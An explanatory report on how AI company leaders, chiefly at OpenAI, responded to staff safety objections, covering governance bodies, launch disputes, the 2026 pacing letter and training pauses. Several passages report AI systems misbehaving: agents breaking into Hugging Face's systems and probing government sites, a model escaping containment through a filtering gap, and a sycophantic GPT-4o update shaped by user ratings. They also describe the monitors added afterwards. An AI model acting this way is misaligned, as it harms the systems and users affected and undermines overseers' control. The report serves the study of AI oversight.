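# How AI Company Leaders Have Responded to Internal Safety Objections

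## How safety objections arise inside AI companies and who decides on them

Since at least 2020, employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have warned their leaders about risks in their companies' work. Some thought their company was releasing a product before testing it properly. Others worried that outsiders could steal the company's models, that a safety team had too little computing power to do its job, or that a new corporate structure would put investors ahead of the public. Most of the publicly known cases come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, with others from Google, Microsoft and Meta. Leaders have sometimes changed their plans after a warning and sometimes gone ahead regardless, and in several cases the person who gave the warning soon left the company. The two sides usually agree on the events but disagree about whether the warning caused what followed.

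### What counts as a safety objection

An internal safety objection is a warning by an employee, made inside the company, that a decision, product or practice creates a risk of harm or a security failure. A researcher who wants the company to spend less on consumer products and more on basic science is disagreeing about strategy, but raises a safety objection by adding that the product schedule leaves no time for testing. Similarly, opposing a restructuring is a safety objection if the employee fears that investors will press for early launches, but not if the employee would simply rather work for a charity.

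Political protest is harder to separate from safety objections. Staff who stage a sit-in against a military contract usually object to the customer or the cause. A rough test of whether an objection is about safety is whether better engineering would resolve it. Better engineering would resolve the complaint that a model is too unreliable to help choose targets, so that complaint is also about safety.

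One person can raise a sound safety objection and also leak a document, which is much of why dismissals are hard to judge. When OpenAI fired safety researchers in autumn 2026, the company alleged a "breach of trust", while the researchers said the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The firings could have that effect even if the researchers did breach trust.

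### Who decides

When a frontier AI company (one that trains models near the limit of what is currently possible) prepares a launch, the head of research normally supplies the model, the head of product proposes a date, and safety staff test the model and report on it. If they disagree, the chief executive or a delegate decides. Budget decisions work in much the same way, though the dispute is often over computing power, since the same chips can train the next product or run safety experiments. A manager usually decides on dismissals, with advice from lawyers and the personnel department, and directors may never hear of them. The board's most direct power is to hire and fire the chief executive.

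In a company as large as Microsoft, AI is one business among many and there are more layers of authority. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) described a Responsible AI Council for difficult decisions, chaired by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it encounters a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce.

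OpenAI's arrangements need more detail, because most of the known disputes happened there. Three bodies matter.

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, is the body most closely involved in launches. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on catastrophic risks, describes the group's duties. Before a major release, staff test the model and send the group a report on what it can do. If the model crosses a threshold that OpenAI labels High, such as the ability to help a novice create a known biological threat, a second report must describe the safeguards and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones.

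The chief executive or a designee, rather than the group, makes the final decision to release, accepts any remaining risk, and decides what resources the safeguards get. These executives can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". They appoint its chair and members, who serve one-year terms, so a member who keeps objecting depends on the executives whose launches are in question for reappointment.

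The framework is also narrow. It covers only what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An employee who thinks a chatbot is bad for lonely teenagers has to raise that safety objection some other way.

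These rules date from April 2025 and are due to change. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The next month, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still applying the framework that September, when Astra became the first model to receive the top rating, Critical, for its cybersecurity abilities (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

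In December 2023, OpenAI announced that its board could hold back a model even if executives considered it safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). Directors had briefly removed chief executive Sam Altman a month earlier. The board now does this work mainly through its Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member until September 2024, when the committee, which had previously made recommendations, gained the power to delay a launch, according to Fortune (2024). Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's job covers both weapons of mass destruction and chatbots that damage people's mental health.

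Under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. The executives who want to release a model therefore supply much of the evidence the committee would use to stop them. The same document also provides for regular contact between the committee and the safety and security teams. This contact may help an employee with an objection more than the committee's formal veto does.

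The committee's powers grew in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit that had founded OpenAI kept control of the new company under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. Delaware's Attorney General also set conditions, reprinted in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. The committee remains part of the nonprofit and can halt a release even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the new company's directors may consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, considers that duty the most important of the 20 concessions the two states obtained.

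The directors may not be independent enough to use these powers. The Delaware Department of Justice required only that two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, stay off the company's board (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). A year later, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors sat on both boards, leaving only the required two, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site.

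The third body is the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI shares with Microsoft, its long-standing investor and supplier of computing power. In a statement for a British government summit, OpenAI (2023) said the board approves either company's decision to deploy a model above a certain level of capability, but not the decision to train one. Microsoft said that the board's procedures date from 2021 and that Microsoft runs its own safety review afterwards, on the finished product. The companies' accounts differ slightly, in that OpenAI called GPT-4 the first model eligible for review, while Microsoft wrote of several, including GPT-4. OpenAI's statement does not include the board's members or voting rule, and OpenAI cautioned in it that the board's role may change.

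An internal safety board can only block models that it reviews. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman once told her company lawyers had cleared a model to skip such a board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting...*). If she is right, the board's formal powers made no difference on that occasion.

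### Routes for an objection, and the cost of using them

All three bodies review models, but none exists mainly to hear engineers' concerns. A worried engineer has to find a way to get the warning to someone with the power to act on it.

The simplest way for an employee to raise a safety objection is to tell a manager, which is quick but leaves no record. A post in the company's internal chat leaves a record and reaches hundreds of colleagues, but nobody in particular has to answer it. A memo to a named executive is better evidence later because it shows who was told what, and when. Some companies also have formal channels. OpenAI lets any employee report suspected violations of its safety framework under a Raising Concerns Policy and promises to investigate. Its employees can also request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for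 highly sensitive information. Microsoft has reporting channels for employees, customers and outsiders. An anonymous hotline gives the caller some protection, although in a small team the details of a complaint tend to reveal who made it. Writing directly to the board bypasses an executive who won't listen, but that executive will probably hold it against the employee.

Since November 2026, OpenAI employees may have had another route for raising safety objections. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that outside organizations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under protocols that cover discussions with employees.

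Most people go to regulators or journalists only as a last resort. Warnings to either are external, but they often repeat ones already raised inside the company. Whistleblower laws generally protect reports to the authorities better than conversations with reporters.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this kind of choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members who think an organization is going wrong can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave. But if leaving is too easy, the most critical members go first, and the organization loses the people who would have complained best. Hirschman also saw a danger in staying. Drawing on a former official's account of Lyndon Johnson's White House during the Vietnam War, he described how people discount a resident doubter's objections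 because they know in advance what he will say. A safety researcher runs the same risk, because colleagues can predict the researcher's opinion from the job title.

Exit is easier for AI researchers than for most employees, since rival companies compete to hire them, but leaving can mean giving up a lot of money. AI companies pay a large part of their staff's earnings in equity that vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments, commonly over four years. If an employee has a $2 million grant that vests evenly over four years, resigning after 18 months means keeping $750,000 and giving up $1.25 million. Being fired usually means losing the same amount. Employment in California is "at will" by default, so an employer can dismiss someone at any time for any reason the law does not forbid, and an employee who speaks up therefore puts the unvested equity at risk. Those who leave may still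 not be free to talk if their severance deal requires a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company.

### Classifying what leaders do

Leaders' responses fall into six kinds, and a single episode can include several of them.

| Response | What leaders do |
|---|---|
| Accommodation | Change a decision, at some cost to themselves, because of the objection |
| Override | Go ahead unchanged, knowing of the objection and having authority over the matter |
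| Withholding resources | Keep the safety work going in name but deny it the staff, money or computing power it needs |
| Dissolving a team | Break up the group that raises objections, or scatter its members among other teams |
| Removal | Dismiss the objector, push them out or take away the role from which they objected, because of the objection |
| Restricting speech | Use contracts, rules or financial threats to stop the objector from repeating the warning |

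Accommodation and removal both contain the word "because", and that is the hard part to prove. A company that fires a critic nearly always gives another reason. Sometimes that reason is real, and sometimes it is a pretext, meaning a stated reason that is not the real one. Four questions help to sort a case before anyone argues about motives:

1. Did the objection come before the decision? A warning that arrives after the launch may still be right, but nobody overrode it.
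2. Did it reach someone with authority? If a middle manager sat on the memo, the company failed in a different way.
3. Did the decision change? A delay counts, and so does a safeguard that leaders added in response.
4. What happened to the objector?

In a hypothetical case, a tester at an AI company finds that a new voice assistant gives dangerous medical advice in 3 of 200 trial conversations. She sends a memo to the head of product three days before the launch. He reads it and launches on time, with a daily usage limit he had already planned. Six weeks later, a reorganization moves her and 40 colleagues to other teams, and she no longer tests products.

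Her objection reached the person who could have stopped the launch three days before the decision. The usage limit was already in the plan, so her objection changed nothing and the case counts as an override. If he had added the limit because of her memo, it would count as a small accommodation. Her transfer is harder to classify. She lost the role she held when she objected, but so did 40 other people, none of whom is known to have objected. Calling her transfer a "removal" would be a guess without more evidence, such as an email about her.

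The override also does not show that the head of product acted in bad faith. He may have known that the assistant already on sale fails twice as often, or other testers may have told him that the three conversations were far-fetched. Safety staff disagree with each other, and an executive who gave every objector a veto would rarely release anything. OpenAI's framework explicitly makes accepting the remaining risk part of the chief executive's job. The outcome of the launch does not settle the question either, because it depends on luck as well as care. Bad faith would be clearer if an executive hid the test results from the board, claimed an approval that nobody had given, or punished the person who wrote the memo.

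There are three competing explanations of the real cases. The most charitable is that leaders listen to objections and sometimes decline them, as anyone in charge must. If so, strong warnings should change decisions more often than weak ones, and objectors should mostly keep their jobs. The second is that leaders suppress dissent, in which case people who object should fare worse than equally able colleagues who keep quiet, and bad news should tend not to reach the board. The third is that competition dictates the outcome almost regardless of who leads, so different companies should override similar warnings, especially when a rival is about to launch. OpenAI has made a written allowance for this kind of pressure. It may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall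 risk, that OpenAI publicly acknowledges it, and that its safeguards remain stricter than the competitor's.

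## Accommodation: cases where leaders changed course

A change of plan counts as an accommodation only if leaders would have kept the old plan had the employee not objected. Few outsiders can check this, so most of the cases below are only possible accommodations.

Several other kinds of change can look like accommodation from outside. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew contract terms that threatened departing employees' equity, but only after a journalist had published them, so it was conceding to publicity. A company that improves its monitoring after a breach is responding to the breach, even if an employee asked for the same monitoring months earlier. When a launch slips because a model is not good enough or the engineers are busy elsewhere, an executive may prefer to say that the company needs more time for safety. Conversely, a company that drops a product as dangerous may cite a change of priorities,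 because that admits less.

### Three product delays

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In the GPT-4 system card, its published account of the model's risks, the company said it had used the interval for safety research, testing by more than 50 outside experts and training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Waiting about seven months was expensive for a company whose public chatbot ran on an older model. But much of that work also made GPT-4 a better product, since similar training teaches a model to refuse requests for bomb recipes and to follow ordinary instructions. Microsoft had also already been using GPT-4 in its Bing chatbot since February.

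No public account links the delay to an employee's warning. The closest is a passage in the system card about forecasters OpenAI recruited to predict how the launch would affect the race between AI companies. They expected that waiting another six months would slow the race, but OpenAI released the model without doing so. The long testing period was real caution, though OpenAI seems to have planned it rather than agreed to it because someone objected.

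OpenAI delayed its open-weight model for a shorter time in July 2025. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it if something goes wrong. Altman had already moved the launch from June to later in the summer, citing an unexpected research result. On 11 July, days before the new date, he postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late. It also published an experiment in which its researchers had trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version stayed below the company's High threshold.

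The safety explanation is believable, because a release that nobody can undo deserves extra checks. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to wait. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, on the day Altman announced the postponement, and OpenAI may have wanted time to improve its own. Waiting three weeks did the company little harm, and no employee is publicly known to have asked for the delay.

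ChatGPT's "adult mode" is the best candidate of the three for a case where leaders changed course. In October 2025 Altman said verified adults would be able to generate erotica from December. OpenAI then moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again, saying it wanted to focus on improvements that mattered to more users. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely, after staff and investors raised concerns about the effects of sexualized AI.

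In this case, staff objected before the decision, including at least one executive. OpenAI had dismissed that executive but denied that the dismissal was connected to the objection. It then dropped the feature, giving up a product that some rivals already sold. However, OpenAI had other reasons to drop it. Its system for estimating users' ages still mistook some minors for adults, its outside advisers on well-being had warned against the feature, and the company was cutting side projects at the time. Staff opposition probably contributed, but it is unknown whether it would have been enough without the investors.

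### The July 2026 letter on pacing

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. "Pacing" means slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can keep up. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, coined the term, according to a letter that she and two colleagues wrote after OpenAI dismissed them that autumn.

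The short statement says that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this is not guaranteed. The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, and there is "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Industry, government and society may therefore need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and the world has no tools for slowing everyone together. The signatories ask the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

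So the letter requests mechanisms for slowing down but doesn't ask anyone to use them yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* drew the same distinction. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that the companies must coordinate to slow. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted AI companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

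The copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August the total had risen to 1,324, according to Willison (2026). The table gives the first-day figures for the four companies with the most signatures; another 18 signatories worked elsewhere. The shares of staff are rough estimates by Andrew Trask, who divided a slightly later count of signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces Trask's figures and the companies' replies.

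| Company | Signatures | Share of staff | Senior signatories | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; several co-founders | Supported the letter and said its own research showed the need for such tools |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer | Said the world may at some point need to pace AI, and hoped to contribute to US-led work on the tools |
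| Google | 191 | 1.9% | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment | No company endorsement reported by 29 July |
| Meta | 62 | Not calculated | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI | No company endorsement reported by 29 July |

The day after publication, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). According to the same article, the companies increasingly agreed that a slowdown might become necessary, but none could risk slowing down alone.

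Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's endorsement of the letter was an accommodation. The letter was public, it made its request to the US government, and some of the people with the most power to slow AI development had signed it. Endorsing it required no sacrifice from the companies and did not commit them to change their own plans. Earlier that year, in February 2026, Anthropic had even withdrawn its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

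The letter is better evidence about what leaders believe. Many of them share their staff's fears and say that competition prevents them from acting alone. Their claim is consistent with competition dictating how companies respond, but a leader who wanted to keep going anyway would also have reason to say this.

### Access for outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving third-party evaluators, outside organizations that assess AI companies' models, wider access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) described the promise as a response to that summer's safety concerns.

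OpenAI was under plenty of pressure by then. It had let two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the Hugging Face breach. Their report showed how large the attack had been but described the investigation as "brief", and many people in AI safety wanted evaluators to have more access. A researcher at Anthropic had also resigned with a public warning, partly because of the breach. OpenAI's own safety staff may have argued for wider access too, but their best-known appeal came afterwards. Wang and the two colleagues dismissed with her in the autumn urged OpenAI to stay committed to working with outside researchers, because they feared it would use their dismissals as an excuse to back out.

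OpenAI replied that the commitment stood and that it agreed with their recommendations. Its later conduct supports the claim that the commitment stood. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, and in November the company announced the embedded assessments by outside evaluators. Giving evaluators this kind of access is a risk for the company, because they can find embarrassing things and publish them. The promise was therefore a substantial change, but on the public evidence it was prompted more by the breach and outside criticism than by an employee's objection.

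### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models twice in 2026, and accounts of the two pauses are easy to confuse.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the first case. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach in July, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and feedback, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI gave no exact dates, but the two weeks seem to have ended by the time of the announcement, so they probably began by 4 August.

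Other work stayed on hold after the two weeks. OpenAI had not begun its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many tasks involving Astra, its next major model, were waiting for more secure computing environments. Smaller experiments and work on customer products continued.

The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in its internet filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) also places the incident on that weekend. A Reuters report carried by KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates it to 2 September, apparently by mistake. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted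 in unexpected ways on federal government websites, and hours later it announced the new pause. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

This general pause was short. KSL reported that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after barring internet access during frontier training. OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October. Six days later, 20 House Democrats still asked Altman to keep the pause in place until there was independent oversight. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), their letter described the pause as covering training, testing and tool use. The lawmakers may have missed the update, or some restrictions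 on testing and tools may have outlasted the pause in training. It is unclear whether the largest training run has gone ahead.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the first pause: the breach, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI later explained that a model at that level, given the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's own rules required it to pause development at that threshold. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to reconcile with the timing, since some of the restrictions began immediately after the breach.

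Two employees warned OpenAI executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the House letter, which cited The New York Times. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. After the breach, OpenAI introduced much of the monitoring that their warnings implied was missing. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers an alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and are expected to pause the work if they can't.

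The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" from securing its research systems. Constantin reported that, according to the company, the new monitors raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead in a later replay of the Hugging Face breach. If so, acting on the employees' warning might have prevented the attack. The pause was costly, but it came after an incident, and the employees' earlier warning makes it reflect worse on OpenAI's leaders.

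OpenAI still did more than its closest rival. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's pauses also show that a company can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks and for part of its work.

### Does accommodation mostly go unreported?

The best argument that accommodation is common is that it is likely to go unreported, because objectors have less reason to speak publicly when they succeed than when they fail. If a tester finds a problem and the head of product postpones the launch by two weeks, the tester has no reason to resign, sue or call a journalist, and the company does not want to announce that its first plan was unsafe.

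If overrides become public more often than accommodations, the public record could badly overstate how often leaders override safety objections. Suppose that staff at one company raise 100 safety objections in a year and that leaders act on 80 of them. If five of the 20 overrides become public, but only one of the 80 accommodations does, outsiders will see leaders overriding five objections out of six, when the actual rate was one in five.

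If leaders accepted most objections, more examples should have surfaced by now. AI companies badly want to look responsible, and OpenAI in particular has spent years answering accusations that it ignores its safety staff. A few documented launches that changed because an employee objected would be a better defense than any general assurance. Companies may withhold such examples to protect the employee, or because plaintiffs could use them as proof that executives knew of a danger, but former employees who think well of their managers could still have described them.

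The known cases give the argument limited support. OpenAI has delayed products and cited safety, and it dropped adult mode, which its staff had opposed. A quiet objection could easily have played a part in any of these decisions about whether or when to release a product. The reported warnings about monitoring are harder to reconcile with the argument, because both the objection and the response are known, and executives refused to act until after the breach.

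## Overriding objections to launch dates at OpenAI and Google

Some leaders weigh a safety objection before overriding it, and they usually leave evidence that they did, such as a reason that addresses the danger, a backup plan or an extra test. Others hear the objection and go ahead without answering it. If an objection never reaches the person who decides, nobody has overridden it, although the public may get the same unsafe product.

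OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The OpenAI researchers thought the chatbot should nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. But they weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users were faring, though there is no public sign that an executive refused it.

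Disputes over launch dates are easier to classify, because safety staff who ask for more time either get it or don't.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then a few months old. Three people told The Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the framework's tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The Post reported in July 2024 that the testers finished in a week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

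Other insiders told Fortune a similar story. According to Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model...*, the teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. They pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she told them the date could not change. Google was due to present its own AI products on 14 May, and OpenAI wanted to launch first. At launch, the safety team had not entirely finished or verified its tests, though its preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe.

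Neither the Post nor Fortune reported how long the tests were originally supposed to take. Other testing took much longer than a week. OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red teamers, people who probe a model for dangerous behavior, access to successive versions from early March to late June. They started about ten weeks before the launch and were still working six weeks after it, partly because OpenAI had held back some multimedia features. The company squeezed only the tests for catastrophic risks into a week, and the team couldn't run those in full until it had the final model.

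OpenAI's spokesperson told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners", but conceded that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said that he had warned Murati and other leaders in April that time would be tight, and that they had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests found anything alarming. The team then rehearsed the tests and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also told the Safety Advisory Group to expect little time with the results. The team member thought a week had been enough, but he also called the timing "squeezed" and said the team had agreed afterwards not to work that way again.

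Leaders overrode the objection, but the fallback plan shows that they had weighed at least part of it. The plan covered what to do if the tests found a problem, but didn't address the risk that exhausted people working to a deadline would miss one. Murati reportedly answered that concern only by saying that the date was fixed.

The staff who complained had not predicted a particular disaster, and they mostly expected GPT-4o to pass the tests. After the launch, a safety researcher found that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, meaning the ability to change what people believe or do. A High rating would have barred release under the company's policy at the time. OpenAI told Fortune that the higher scores came from a flaw in the later tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* gives the official rating for persuasion as borderline medium, with the other three risk categories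 low. More testing time might have settled this disagreement before the launch. Fortune reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework. No catastrophe of the kind the tests were meant to prevent has been publicly traced to GPT-4o.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o's schedule

Families have since blamed the rushed schedule for harm to ChatGPT users. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August, and the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported their claim that the deadline had made proper testing impossible. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that Altman moved up GPT-4o's launch, which had been planned for later in the year, after learning of Google's plans. They also allege that OpenAI compressed "months of planned safety evaluation" into a week and that Altman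 personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. Other plaintiffs make much the same allegations in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

The complaints add little evidence about the schedule. The Raines cite "reports" for their claim that testing was compressed, and the employee they quote about the party is the Post's anonymous source. Fortune's source said that Murati refused the extra time. Neither news report describes Altman personally overruling the testers, though he may well have set the date and left her to defend it. The Raines also say the launch caused an "immediate exodus" of safety researchers, starting with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who resigned the next day. But Sutskever had been absent from the company since the failed attempt to remove Altman six months earlier.

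The parents also argue that the rush could have affected their son because it forced OpenAI to write contradictory rules for the model's behavior. ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests about self-harm and point people to crisis services, but also to assume good intentions and not to ask users what they meant. If so, the model had no good way to find out whether a request that sounded innocent came from someone in danger.

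That is plausible, but the extra time testers wanted would not necessarily have saved Raine. The rushed tests were for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, and such tests are unlikely to reveal how a chatbot treats a distressed teenager over several months. OpenAI had also updated GPT-4o repeatedly by the time he died. In court, the company's lawyers argued that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had disguised his intentions to get around its warnings, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also says it tested GPT-4o extensively for mental health risks before releasing it, Times of AI reported. Tech Justice Law filed three more suits against OpenAI in October (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

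Some OpenAI employees had foreseen this kind of harm in an earlier dispute. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the company's language model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She was worried about Replika, an app that used the model for chatbot companions. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Nobody has shown that the staff who asked Murati for more time in 2024 made the same argument.

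### The April 2025 update that flattered users

The best-documented override concerns an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. OpenAI published an explanation a week later, and current and former employees described the decision to The New York Times.

Engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which small groups of users try different versions. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day when using it. But OpenAI also had experts talk to each new model at length to see how it behaved, and the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH seemed too eager to keep conversations going and too extravagant in its praise.

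The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. Three employees told the Times that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy, its habit of telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that no one had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. According to the company, some testers were more worried about tone and style, though others felt the behavior was slightly off. If the employees are right, leaders had a specific diagnosis before the launch.

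OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the trial had liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy at the time, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The problem itself partly explained the good user data. During training, a model receives scores for its answers and learns to favor the kinds that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, so the new score probably weakened the effect of the one that had kept flattery in check. The A/B tests then measured whether users liked a model that training had made more likable. Only the testers were in a position to notice that something was wrong,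 and leaders gave their opinion less weight because it didn't come with numbers.

Users complained almost at once. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. But it restored GG, a version from late March that was one of "the last couple of" updates Altman had publicly described as too sycophantic. According to the Times, OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the model's gains in math, science and coding.

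The testers had correctly identified the behavior that made HH a failure, though there is no record that they predicted deaths. The Times identified almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, including Raine, and nine needed hospital treatment. HH cannot have caused most of these cases, since it was available for only a few days, and Raine died two weeks before its release. The milder GG probably did more damage because hundreds of millions of people used it for months. OpenAI had been unwilling to give up a more capable model over GG's flattery, even after seeing what was wrong with HH.

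### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including deception and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, based on testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, sometimes let volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI kept the promise to test, publishing sycophancy measurements for GPT-5 when it released the model in August 2025. Outside researchers found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems. In October the company said it would also test future models for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, as a standard part of its pre-release safety checks.

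It is much less clear whether testers can now stop a launch that users would like. OpenAI's promise covered cases where its experts disliked a model that had done well in A/B tests, but there is no public example of the company holding back an update for that reason. An unannounced veto would leave little public evidence, so the lack of an example doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise.

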